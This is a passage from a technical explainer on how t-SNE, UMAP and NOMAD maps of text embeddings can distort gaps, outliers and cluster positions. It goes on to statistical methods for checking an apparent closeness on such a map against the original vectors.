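$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{t-SNE}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\lVert y_i-s\,\tilde y_i\rVert^2$$

Here ỹ_i is document i's position on the PCA map, and s rescales that map to the current size of the layout. Setting λ = 0 gives plain t-SNE, and λ = 1 gives PCA. They found 0.15 a good compromise. On the same brain-cell data, the map kept PCA's division into three broad classes and still showed the small clusters within them. They report that, in a comparison of ten algorithms on eleven datasets, DREAMS balanced the two aims better than earlier methods.

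All but one of those datasets had prominent structure at both scales. Text may gain less, because PCA captured so little of the variation in the Wikipedia paragraphs that pulling documents towards their positions on the PCA map would restore little of the original arrangement.

Duderstadt and colleagues compared NOMAD with other GPU programs on arXiv papers and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With enough passes through the data, NOMAD matched or beat them on neighbourhood preservation and random triplet accuracy. A fast version of t-SNE quickly reached good neighbourhood scores but had poor triplet accuracy, perhaps because it lacked early exaggeration and an informative starting layout. Duderstadt and colleagues report no triplet accuracy for PubMed or Wikipedia, so we don't know how well those two maps keep the arrangement of distant subjects.

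## Which patterns does the layout create or hide?

Readers notice a map's larger features, such as white gaps, dense clusters, distant islands and stray dots at the edge, but few compare lists of ten neighbours. The forces in the layout help shape all of these features, and some reflect the original vectors much less than they appear to.

### Gaps between clusters

A wide gap between two groups of documents on a t-SNE map can't show how different the groups are, because adding the same constant to every squared distance between embeddings leaves the map unchanged. Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, described this invariance as a strength of the method. Bergam and colleagues later used it to prove how misleading a map can be.

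The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine similarity, so lowering every similarity by 0.5 adds 1 to every squared distance. Suppose a collection has two large clusters, and the similarity between documents is 0.9 within a cluster and 0.5 across clusters. The squared distances are then 0.2 and 1.0. In a second collection, where the similarities are 0.4 and 0.0, they are 1.2 and 2.0.

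With σ² = 0.2, the exponential in t-SNE's link strength is 0.61 within a cluster and 0.082 between clusters in the first collection, and 0.050 and 0.0067 in the second. The ratio is 7.4 in both, so after t-SNE divides by each document's total, the two collections have the same link strengths and therefore the same maps.

The original vectors differ a lot, however. Bergam and colleagues measure this with the silhouette score, which for document i is

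$$S(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

where a(i) is its average distance to the other documents in its cluster and b(i) is its average distance to the documents in the nearest other cluster. The score of a collection is the average over all its documents. It is 1 for perfectly compact, separate clusters, around 0 for clusters with no separation, and negative if documents are closer to another cluster than to their own.

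t-SNE also ignores scale, since σ grows or shrinks with the distances. Combining the two properties gives a third collection with the same map, made by shrinking the first collection's squared distances to a tenth and adding 1.9.

| Similarity within clusters | Similarity between clusters | Squared distances | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 and 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 and 2.0 | 0.23 |
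| 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.92 and 2.00 | 0.02 |

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset, there is an "impostor" dataset with exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity but half the silhouette score, or a hundredth of it. They built an impostor for a standard dataset of 2,638 single cells. Its map was hard to tell from the original's, although the distances between points in the impostor dataset were all nearly equal.

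The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. A gap on the map is therefore better evidence of which documents are nearest to each other than of how near they are.

An exact impostor for n documents needs n − 1 dimensions, so a 768-dimensional model could never produce one for a million articles. But it could come close, and so could ordinary noise, as the end of this section explains. Many people also reduce their vectors with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact invariance. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps after this step.

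Part of what t-SNE ignores may not matter much for embedding models. The contrastive loss also ignores such constants, so training does not distinguish the first two collections in the table, though it does distinguish them from the third. At the temperature of 0.02 used for Nomic Embed v2, a wrong text whose similarity is 0.4 lower than the right one's has e⁻²⁰ times its weight in the loss, or about one 500-millionth. If its similarity is only 0.04 lower, it has 14% of the weight, which is enough to matter in training. A t-SNE map can show both differences as the same gap.

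### Gaps through a continuum

t-SNE can also open a gap where the original groups overlap. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in the plane. These data were already two-dimensional, so a perfect map was possible. t-SNE nevertheless drew two separate clusters and moved the points from the overlap to one side or the other.

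In one experiment, researchers added a point and moved it in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of another. At each step, they kept all the other dots on the map fixed and calculated where the added point would have the lowest loss. Around halfway, two positions had low loss, one in each cluster, with higher loss between them. When the point moved from 47% to 48% of the way, its best position jumped from one cluster to the other.

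The layout can also hide the fact that a document has two subjects. An article about a footballer who became a minister might have a vector midway between sport and politics, but its dot would probably land in one cluster, and a small change in the wording could move it to the other. Even if a corpus has many such articles, the map can show an empty gap between the two subjects.

UMAP can place similar handwritten digits far apart. In *EmbedOR* (2025), a comparison of layout methods, UMAP placed the 1s far from both the 4s and the 7s, although short links connected some of these digits in the original data. The gap on the map hides how a sloppily written 7 can resemble a 1.

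A low perplexity creates smaller gaps. When Liu and colleagues reduced it from 50 to 5, their two clouds broke up into many small clusters in arbitrary places, because the loss then had many local minima and dots got stuck in the first one they reached. Real data from 421 mouse stem cells also split into false clusters at a perplexity of 3, most of which disappeared at about 25. A higher perplexity doesn't always prevent false gaps, though. At 150, t-SNE still split a smooth, rolled-up sheet of 1,000 points into two pieces.

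UMAP's number of neighbours plays much the same role as perplexity. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a study of how a language model develops during training, used settings from 15 neighbours to the equivalent of 8,000 for its UMAP maps and dismissed any pattern that did not appear on every map. This rule may discard some small but real clusters, but it protects against clusters that depend on a single setting.

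### What remains when only ranks count

NOMAD Projection discards more information about distances than t-SNE does. t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the distances and any constant added to them, but it still uses their relative spacing. If a document's nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.80 and the next thirty are all around 0.30, t-SNE gives the nearest neighbour most of the pull. With 64 neighbours, NOMAD gives it 3.9% of the pull, the same as if all the similarities were between 0.79 and 0.80.

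NOMAD's attractive forces depend only on the order of the distances within each cell. A document far from everything else is therefore pulled towards its nearest neighbours as strongly as a document with close neighbours. The actual distances affect only the division into cells and the starting positions from PCA.

According to byemarianne, Duderstadt uses ranks because contrastive training reliably gets the order of similarities right but not their exact sizes. If so, NOMAD may lose little by ignoring the sizes of small differences. But the difference between a nearest neighbour with a similarity of 0.80 and one with a similarity of 0.30 is unlikely to be noise, and a reader can't recover it from the map.

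### Tight clusters and loose ones

*InfoClus* (2025), which presents a method for explaining clusters on maps, warns that t-SNE factors out differences in density by using a separate bandwidth for each document. A dense patch on the map may therefore not be a group of almost identical documents. For example, a thousand stubs written from one template and a thousand varied essays on philosophy could form clusters of similar size, even if the stubs' vectors were much closer together.

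How tightly UMAP packs dots together depends partly on the step size it uses to move them. Islam and Fleischer (2025) found in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* that the pull between two linked dots can be so strong at short range that they jump past each other and end up farther apart. With the default settings and a step size of 1, this happens whenever the dots are less than 1.07 apart. UMAP avoids the problem by gradually reducing the step size to zero, which lets linked dots settle close together.

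When Islam and Fleischer kept the step size constant, the average distance between linked digits on the map rose from 0.56 to 1.71. Some of that increase came from the whole map growing, but the distance still almost tripled after they corrected for scale. The images and links were the same in both cases, so the change came entirely from how the program moved the dots.

The forces can also give a cluster its shape. *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits* models mathematically how t-SNE lays out a single uniform cluster, in which no documents are systematically closer to each other than to the rest. The model predicts a thin ring, and numerical experiments support this. Such a ring would not mean that the subject varies around it or that something is missing in the middle.

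### Islands that change places

Suppose a map has three clusters of a thousand documents each, with no links between clusters. If two clusters of the same shape swap places, every link keeps its length because all the links are within clusters. The total repulsion between dots also stays the same, because it depends only on their distances on the map, not on which documents they represent. The loss is therefore the same before and after the swap, and nothing in the algorithm favours either arrangement.

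This explains Duderstadt's "moon effect". Islands in real maps usually have a few links to other clusters, but these may be too few to fix the islands' positions, and a spring pulls only weakly across a long distance. The starting positions and random draws then largely determine where an island ends up.

Two maps of the same data can also differ at a smaller scale. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two UMAP maps of the same nerve-fibre data, made with the same default settings. A group of points from one class lies between parts of another class on one map but not on the other.

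The distance between clusters is no more reliable than their order. Islam and Fleischer found that in UMAP it depends mainly on the repulsion between points, which doesn't depend on subject matter. Clusters joined by many links, such as those of similar-looking digits, do tend to stay close together. But a reader who sees two neighbouring clusters can't tell whether links pulled them together or there was no room for them elsewhere on the map.

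Starting from PCA makes the arrangement more repeatable but not more accurate, because the repeated pattern may come from a projection that kept only a small part of the variation in the text. Duderstadt advises using the original vectors to compare two distant clusters.

### Directions

Duderstadt found that moving up in one region of a Wikipedia map led to more "animal-like" articles, from orchids and trees through snails to moths. Moving up had no such meaning elsewhere on the map. He says the most common mistake people make with these maps is to assume that what a direction means in one region holds for the whole map.

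Directions on a PCA map have a fixed meaning because each axis is one direction in the original space. Moving up by one unit corresponds to the same change in the vectors everywhere on the map. Directions on t-SNE, UMAP and NOMAD maps have no fixed meaning, because the loss depends only on the distances between dots, and rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change those distances.

The layout can also rotate an isolated cluster independently of the rest. A 90-degree turn about the cluster's centre leaves the distances within it unchanged and changes its distances to faraway dots only slightly in proportion. Links to nearby clusters may hold one edge in place, but which edge they hold may differ between clusters. Two clusters could therefore both run from old to recent papers, one from left to right and the other from top to bottom.

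A gradient within one cluster can still be informative. Checking whether it corresponds to a direction in the original space requires comparing the vectors at its two ends, because the layout may have straightened a curved path.

### Outliers

People often look at the edge of a map for documents that don't belong. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't show how extreme such a document is. They measure extremeness with an outlier number α, which is the width of the empty strip separating one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller than that). When the diameter is at least 1, α = 5 means the strip is five times as wide as that diameter.

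On any finished t-SNE map of a large collection, an outlier's distance from the other points is at most about 3.27 times the diameter of those points, even if it was a million times their diameter in the original space.

The proof compares a document's share of the total link strength with its dot's share of the total closeness on the map. However remote the document is, its own links give it at least 1/(2n) of the link strength, where n is the number of documents. t-SNE adjusts the map to bring the two shares as close together as it can. If the dot were ten map-widths from all the others, its share of the closeness would be only about 1/(100n), fifty times too small. The pull on the dot would then be stronger than the push, and it would move back towards the rest.

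In practice, t-SNE hides outliers much more thoroughly than the theorem requires, rarely showing one with α above 0.2. Bergam and colleagues tested this on a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 measurements for each transaction. All 50 fraudulent transactions were outliers in the original space. PCA kept most of them apart from the ordinary transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in.

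Retracted papers were easy to spot on the map of PubMed because many of them resembled each other and so formed clusters. A single fraudulent paper unlike any other would have landed beside the papers least different from it.

Embedding vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so none can be extremely far from the rest. An outlier among them is a document with no close neighbours, such as an article whose best match has a similarity of 0.2 in a collection where 0.8 is normal. t-SNE still pulls such an article towards its best matches.

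Liu and colleagues mapped an image classifier's vectors for photographs from the ten categories it had learned, mixed with pictures of textures, which belonged to none of them. Some of the textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In the original space, these textures resembled both the photographs and the other textures, so the map made their membership look much more certain than it was.

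To find such cases, Liu and colleagues scored each dot by how far it would jump if its original vector moved a moderate distance. In the three clusters they examined, a misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine photograph about three times out of four. The score helps choose which dots to check, but many errors would remain.

### Clusters that disappear

A t-SNE map shows almost no sign of extreme outliers, but a single point in the middle of the data can badly distort it. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters merged in the map.

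A point midway between two clusters is far from both in two or three dimensions, but in many dimensions it can be closer to every document than the documents are to each other. In the second collection in the table above, where similarity is 0.4 within a cluster and 0.0 between clusters, a vector of length 1 that points in the average direction has a similarity of about 0.45 with every document. That makes it every document's nearest neighbour, an extreme case of a hub, and its links connect the two clusters.

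In the first collection, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the same kind of vector would have a similarity of about 0.84 with every document. That is below 0.9, so the documents' nearest neighbours would still be in their own clusters. The two collections have identical t-SNE maps, so a reader can't tell from the map which kind of collection it shows, but adding a document with the average direction could ruin one map and hardly affect the other.

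A low perplexity makes the damage worse because more of each document's link strength then goes to its nearest neighbour. At the lowest possible perplexity, 1, all of it does. Bergam and colleagues prove that at this setting one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no clusters.

They also tried both kinds of added point on text. They used 2,225 BBC News articles on business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They scored each map by the silhouette of the original articles, treating the five subjects as clusters. Adding 220 points between the clusters, about 10% of the collection, could halve the score, but adding 1,100 outliers, about 50%, did not degrade the clusters.

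Bergam and colleagues made each of the 220 artificial points by averaging the centre of a large group with ten random articles, so that the points would connect different subjects. The experiment shows that a map without clear clusters is weak evidence that the vectors have no clusters. Real corpora may contain documents with a similar effect, such as news round-ups or pages that are mostly a site's menu, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

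### What is known about UMAP

All of these proofs concern t-SNE. Verma, one of Bergam's co-authors, says in the talk *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* that there are "absolutely no (theoretical) results on UMAP". The team has only experiments for UMAP, which support similar conclusions, with some differences.

| Test | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor of the single-cell data | same map | similar clusters in different positions |
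| Nearly equal distances, slightly altered | very different maps | very different maps |
| One point added at the average | clusters merge | weaker effect; several points can change the clusters' shapes |
| Extreme outliers | often at the edge of a cluster | often deep inside a cluster |

UMAP's formula suggests why impostors work on it too. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour, so any constant added to the plain distances cancels, as a constant added to the squared distances does in t-SNE. The experiment's impostors had a constant added to their squared distances rather than their plain distances, which may be why the match on UMAP was only approximate.

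UMAP's treatment of outliers is arguably worse for a reader, because an outlier in the middle of a cluster looks typical, while one at the edge might attract some attention. On the BBC articles, adding outliers could also reduce the quality of UMAP's clusters.

NOMAD wasn't part of these tests. Its use of ranks makes similar failures likely, but nobody has measured them on a map of Wikipedia.

### When real clusters do appear

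Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE moves documents from the same well-separated cluster towards each other during early exaggeration. The proof did not rule out different clusters ending up on top of one another.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled that out. They call a map a full visualisation if any two documents from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any document in another cluster. t-SNE produces such a map with high probability if the data meet the following conditions for some number γ:

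- Each cluster has a typical squared distance b, and every document has at least 51% of its cluster within that distance.
- No two documents in the cluster have a squared distance below b/(1+γ).
- Documents in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their clusters' values of b.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of documents.

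t-SNE can separate clusters even when their centres are close together compared with the clusters' width. For round, bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, a distance of about d^(1/4) between centres is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a typical point is about d^(1/2) from its own centre. For 768 dimensions, these distances are 5.3 and 27.7. A random projection onto a plane would need the centres to be on the order of d^(1/2) apart. In an example with ten such clusters, PCA merged them into a featureless cloud, while t-SNE separated them.

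Text probably breaks the second condition. For 60 million documents with b = 0.2 and a squared distance of 1.0 between clusters, as in the first collection, the third condition allows a γ of at most 0.22. The second condition then requires any two documents in a cluster to have a squared distance of at least 0.164, which means a similarity of at most 0.92. A single pair of near-identical stubs could violate this. t-SNE may well show the clusters anyway, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work that found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. Those datasets did not meet the conditions either.

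The theorem also guarantees only that sufficiently well-separated clusters will appear on the map. Clusters on the map may not have been well separated in the original space, as the impostor datasets show.

### Exaggeration or noise filter?

Lee and Verleysen attribute t-SNE's success to additive invariance. Distances in many dimensions are nearly equal, whereas those on a flat map range from almost nothing to the map's full width. No map can match the original distances, but one could match them if a large constant were subtracted from their squares. t-SNE produces the same map with or without this subtraction, so it gets the benefit and the constant doesn't have to be known.

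The constant added to the squared distances may be mostly noise. Suppose each document in the first collection receives a random disturbance, spread over 768 dimensions, with a squared length of 0.5. Any two disturbances are nearly at right angles, so they add about 1.0 to every squared distance, usually to within 0.1. The squared distances of 0.2 and 1.0 become roughly 1.2 and 2.0, the values in the second collection. A t-SNE map of the noisy vectors would still show the two clusters clearly. If the disturbance had nothing to do with the documents' content, it would be unfair to say that the map exaggerates the gap between the clusters.

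Bergam and colleagues accept that the invariance may be useful in this way. In one of their experiments, they generated two clusters in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became more equal as the number of dimensions grew, but the maps looked much the same and correctly showed both clusters each time.

Whether the gap misleads depends on what the constant consists of. In a text embedding, part of the constant may be noise, but part may be the details that distinguish each article from all others, including those on the same subject. These details matter to a reader who wants to know how similar two articles are, or whether a model sharply distinguishes two subjects, but not to one who only wants a list of subjects.

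Near-duplicates limit the benefit of subtracting a constant from a document's squared distances. The constant can't exceed the squared distance to the document's nearest neighbour, because the result would be negative, and that distance is close to zero if the corpus contains scanned copies or lightly edited versions of the same text. Lee and Verleysen suggest treating all distances below a threshold, such as the distance to a document's tenth neighbour, as equal. The usual t-SNE formula has no such threshold, so a few near-copies can take most of a document's link strength and leave little to connect it to the rest of its subject.

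## How can a closeness on the map be checked against the original vectors?

A layout can put two groups of documents side by side for reasons unrelated to their content, so a surprising closeness needs checking against the original vectors. A thorough check has five steps: compute the similarity, find its rank among all documents, check the relation in both directions, compare it with random and matched pairs, and repeat the comparison over whole groups. The published check of Homer and the frog only compared two similarities.

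### What does a similarity of 0.7 mean?

Computing the cosine similarity of two vectors takes a fraction of a second, but the number means little by itself. Many models give high similarities to unrelated texts because their vectors point in a narrow range of directions instead of spreading out evenly, a property called anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured anisotropy in nineteen models, using sentences from seven standard datasets. The table shows five of these models. GPT-2 is a general language model, and the other four are embedding models trained contrastively.

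| Model | Average similarity of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| BGE-large | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.41 | 2.6% |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.71 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41% |

A similarity of 0.7 would be striking with MiniLM and slightly below average with multilingual-E5-large.

When all vectors have length 1, the average similarity of random pairs equals the squared length of the collection's average vector. For multilingual-E5-large, that vector has a length of about 0.84, so the texts share a large common component. If every vector contained it to the same degree, subtracting it would turn a similarity s into

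$$\frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

where m is the average similarity of random pairs. With m = 0.71, a similarity of 0.75 becomes 0.14, and one of 0.85 becomes 0.48. With MiniLM's m of 0.02, 0.75 hardly changes.

A common component of this kind raises the similarities without changing their order. Parupudi's results fit this. On the ten models that spread their variance fairly evenly, including multilingual-E5-large, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the datasets' labels by only 0.001 on average.

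GPT-2 has a worse problem, because a single coordinate dominates every cosine. On the nine models with this kind of crowding, the best alternative measures beat cosine by 0.055. They either compare the order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, which limits the influence of one huge coordinate. On the same models, removing the ten strongest directions raised cosine's average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42. On the evenly spread models it lowered the correlation slightly, apparently because those directions carried useful information.

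For a map made with an ordinary embedding model, the order of the similarities is therefore usually more reliable than their size. But Parupudi did not test BGE-M3, Nomic Embed v2, or matching across languages. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that recent text models differ in how evenly they fill the space, so a baseline from one model doesn't apply to another. The baseline is easy to measure on the mapped collection. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) averages the similarity of 10,000 random pairs, which is plenty for an average but far too few to show how often extreme values occur.

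### From a similarity to a rank

A rank does not depend on the scale of the similarity scores. To find the frog's rank for Homer, one computes Homer's similarity to every document in the collection and counts how many score higher than the frog. For 60 million vectors of 1,024 numbers, this takes about 61 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do quickly. The vectors fill about 250 gigabytes, so a program may have to read them from disk in pieces.

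The nearest-neighbour graph behind the map can't replace this count, because it lists only a few dozen neighbours per document.

An article's rank among Homer's nearest neighbours also needs a point of comparison. If about 3,000 articles deal with Homer and his works, an article about a frog at rank 400 is remarkable, because it is closer to Homer than most of them are. At rank 400,000 it would still be in the top 1% of the collection, but hundreds of thousands of other articles would be closer. On a multilingual map, it makes sense to count each subject only once, because Homer's first hundred or so neighbours may all be "Homer" in other languages.

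### Hubs and one-sided neighbours

Nearest-neighbour relations are asymmetric, as *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) points out, so the frog may rank high among Homer's neighbours while Homer ranks low among the frog's. An article on an isolated subject must have some nearest neighbour, and that neighbour may have thousands of other articles closer to it. If the frog is Homer's 400th neighbour and Homer is the frog's 20,000th, the pair's closeness is much less notable than it would seem from the first rank alone.

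Some one-sided relations come from hubs, which are texts that are neighbours of many others. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) found a few hubs in the vectors of Sentence-BERT, a family of text embedding models. Most texts were neighbours of few others or none.

*GICDM* (2026) reports figures on hubs among vectors of photographs. In the mildest case, where the vectors had 1,024 dimensions like BGE-M3's, the top 1% of photographs appeared among the five nearest neighbours of others more than four times as often as the average photograph, and another 10% never appeared. Without hubs, one would expect a factor of slightly more than two, and fewer than 1% that never appear. Comparable recent figures for a large text collection would be more useful here, since hubs depend on the data as well as the model.

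Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that points there are closer to all the others, which makes neighbour relations one-sided. With vectors of length 1, a document's average similarity to the whole collection is its dot product with the average vector, so one pass through the data is enough to find likely hubs. If the average document scores 0.30 and the frog scores 0.45, the frog's similarity to a typical document is 0.15 higher than average, whether or not that document is about Homer.

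*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* introduced a widely used correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-r(x)-r(y)$$

Here r(x) is the average similarity between x and its k nearest neighbours, and r(y) is the same for y. A pair scores well only if the two vectors are close compared with how close each is to its own nearest neighbours. Adding a constant to every similarity leaves the score unchanged, because the constant is added twice and subtracted twice. The correction therefore also removes the kind of inflation found in multilingual-E5-large.

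Suppose Homer's similarity is 0.60 with the frog and 0.58 with the Iliad, and r is 0.62 for Homer, 0.68 for the frog and 0.60 for the Iliad. The corrected scores are −0.10 for the frog and −0.06 for the Iliad, so the Iliad now ranks above the frog.

The method was designed for two sets of words, each in a different language, and r measures a word's similarity to its neighbours in the other language. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) applies it this way to sentences in African languages, with k = 10. In a single collection, the frog article's ten nearest neighbours would probably be articles about other frogs, so r would mostly measure how much the frog articles resemble one another. Computing r from the ten nearest articles on other subjects would be closer to the original design.

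Nielsen and Hansen reduced hubness by about 75% on one Sentence-BERT model by combining two correction methods. The corrected neighbours were somewhat better, since the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by about 9%. But correction can also remove real similarities. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers have developed many ways to reduce hubness but paid little attention to whether hubs are always a nuisance. A general article such as "Animal" may really be similar to thousands of others. Reporting results with and without the correction avoids having to decide in advance whether the hubs are a problem.

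### Random pairs and matched pairs

Random pairs show how similar two arbitrary documents are, but they are often too easy a comparison. If the Homer and frog articles both come from the Dutch Wikipedia, they may be more similar than most random pairs only because most random pairs mix two languages. A matched pair shares such features with the pair being checked. For example, one could replace the Dutch stub about a frog with a Dutch stub of the same length about a beetle.

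It helps to match both sides. Let H be Homer, V the Roman poet Virgil, f the frog and b the beetle, and compute

$$D=s(H,f)-s(H,b)-s(V,f)+s(V,b)$$

Suppose Homer's similarity is 0.52 to the frog and 0.47 to the beetle, while Virgil's is 0.50 to the frog and 0.46 to the beetle. Homer is closer to the frog by 0.05, but Virgil is too, by 0.04, so D is 0.01, and only that much of the difference is specific to Homer. Any fixed amount added to all of one document's similarities cancels in D, including most of the advantage of a hub.

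### From one pair to a group

A single pair can be an exception, so the last step is to repeat the comparison with many documents. For example, one could take 200 frog articles, 200 matched beetle articles and 50 articles about Homer and his works, then compare the Homer articles' average similarity to the frog articles with their average similarity to the beetle articles.

This gives 10,000 pairs of a Homer article and a frog article, but the pairs are not independent, because one odd Homer article affects 200 of them. A fair test therefore shuffles articles rather than pairs. A program randomly reassigns the labels "frog" and "beetle" among the 400 animal articles, recomputes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. If only ten of the shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, chance would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand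 tries.

The size of the difference also matters. If the frogs' average similarity to Homer were higher by 0.02 and similarities within each group had a standard deviation of 0.03, a random frog would be closer to Homer than a random beetle about 68% of the time. That tendency is too weak to explain why a whole cluster of frogs would end up beside him on the map.

González-Márquez and colleagues checked all the COVID-19 papers on the PubMed map, not just a few that looked odd.

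### 1.8 quadrillion chances for a coincidence

Sixty million documents form 1.8 quadrillion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million probability occurs about 1.8 billion times among them.

Suppose, for example, that similarities between unrelated documents follow a bell curve with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. One pair in a million would exceed 0.54. The most similar pair of all would reach about 0.70, eight standard deviations above the average, even though the two documents are unrelated. Real similarities may have more extreme values than a bell curve, in which case unrelated pairs could score even higher.

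Nobody looks at all these pairs, but a map helps readers find the unusual ones. The layout algorithm places documents with high similarities close together, and the reader then looks for neighbours that seem out of place. Dividing the map into labelled regions reduces the number of possible coincidences, but many remain. A flat map with 10,000 regions has up to about 30,000 pairs of regions that share a border. If one in a thousand looks strange by chance, a reader could find about 30 strange pairs.

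An analyst can't fairly test an idea on the same documents it came from. De Bodt and colleagues see maps as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test in a separate, confirmatory step. One way is to set aside a random half of the documents before making the map. The analyst explores the other half, writes down a precise claim, such as "frog genera are closer to Homer than matched beetle genera", and then tests it once on the original vectors of the reserved half.

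Suppose the analyst tests all 30 false leads this way and accepts only results that chance would produce at most once in 3,000 tries. The probability that any of them passes is about 1%. Without a reserved half, the analyst would have to correct for all 30,000 bordering pairs, and keeping that probability at about 1% would require a threshold of one in 3 million.

Translations and near-copies of an article have to stay in the same half as the original, or the test partly repeats the exploration. Testing on a reserved half also doesn't rule out causes that affect both halves. If frog articles are close to Homer because they all follow one template, the reserved articles will be close to Homer too. Since a collection has few articles about Homer, the analyst may have to use the same Homer vector in both halves. The result then applies to other frogs but not necessarily to other Greek poets.

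A result from a single random division can be due to chance, so repeating the division is worthwhile if the researcher fixes the claim in advance. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which looks for words without an equivalent in another language, uses 100 random divisions into training and test words. It combines these with ten kinds of embedding and four ways of transforming the vectors, and computes hub-corrected similarities in all 4,000 resulting spaces. All the training sets exclude the words without an equivalent.

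### Did any links bring the groups together?

A relation can hold in the original vectors without being the reason for a closeness on the map. The nearest-neighbour graph can help to settle this, because it contains all the links that the layout algorithm used. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* proposes a measure called precision. For document i, it is

$$P_i=\frac{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same group}}w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

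where w_ij is the strength of the link between i and j. If every frog article has a precision of 1, all their links lead to other frogs, and nothing pulled the cluster towards Homer or anywhere else. If the precision is 0.95, one can look up where the other 5% leads.

This check needs group labels but not a finished map, so it can separate errors in the graph from errors in the layout. A better layout won't reliably separate two groups that the graph mixes. If two groups are separate in the graph but overlap on the map, the layout caused the overlap.

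### Dots that could have landed elsewhere

The checks so far apply to a closeness that someone has already noticed. Other methods search the whole map for unreliable places. The perturbation score of Liu and colleagues, which flagged misplaced texture images in their experiment, measures how far a dot would jump if its document were slightly different. They keep all other dots fixed and define f_i(x) as the position with the lowest loss for document i if its vector were x. The score is

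$$\max_{e}\;\lVert f_i(x_i+\lambda e)-y_i\rVert$$

where y_i is the dot's current position and λ is the size of the change. The direction e is one of six: the three directions along which the collection varies most, and their opposites.

Keeping the other dots fixed makes sense only if one document hardly affects their positions. Liu and colleagues tested this on four datasets by adding a point and continuing the layout from the existing map. With 5,000 points, the rest of the map changed by 3 to 4%. The assumption could fail for a hub that links two clusters, as it did when a single added point made two clusters merge.

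They also define a singularity score for very small changes. It is high where the loss is nearly flat in some direction, so that a tiny change in the vector moves the dot a long way. High scores appear all over a t-SNE map when the perplexity is too low, but mostly at the edges of clusters when it is better set. For the mouse stem cells, selecting the perplexity by singularity score gave 25, a better value than the 3 obtained with one version of an earlier method, scDEED.

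The perturbation score is good at locating a tear. On the rolled-up sheet that t-SNE split in two, high scores marked the points along the split. Two earlier methods, scDEED and EMBEDR, flagged most of the sheet without showing where it had torn. On the texture images, the perturbation score also beat two standard methods for detecting unusual data, averaging 0.75 against their 0.70 and 0.41 on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5.

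A dot with a low score can still be a false neighbour. An article with no close relatives, for example, may have only one good position on the map, next to documents it doesn't resemble. The score is also computed with all other dots fixed, so it can't show that a whole group of dots could have ended up somewhere else.

Computing time also limits the use of perturbation scores. On a laptop, with a dataset of 5,000 images, an exact score took 35 seconds per dot and an approximate one took 7 seconds. The time per dot grows in proportion to the number of documents, so an approximate score for one dot among 60 million would take about a day, which is feasible for a few suspicious dots but not for the whole map.

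### Repeating the layout

Running the layout again shows more directly which features depend on chance. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) does this for 31 datasets, using UMAP with its default settings. It makes 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 maps of each larger dataset with fewer than 2 million, and ten maps of each of the rest. It then rotates and rescales the maps to match a reference map and measures how much they differ.

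The maps varied much more between runs on some datasets than on others. On one artificial dataset of circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Taking the median of each point's positions across the runs recovered the real clusters without the need to choose a single map. Another option is to draw an ellipse around each dot to show where it landed in the other runs.

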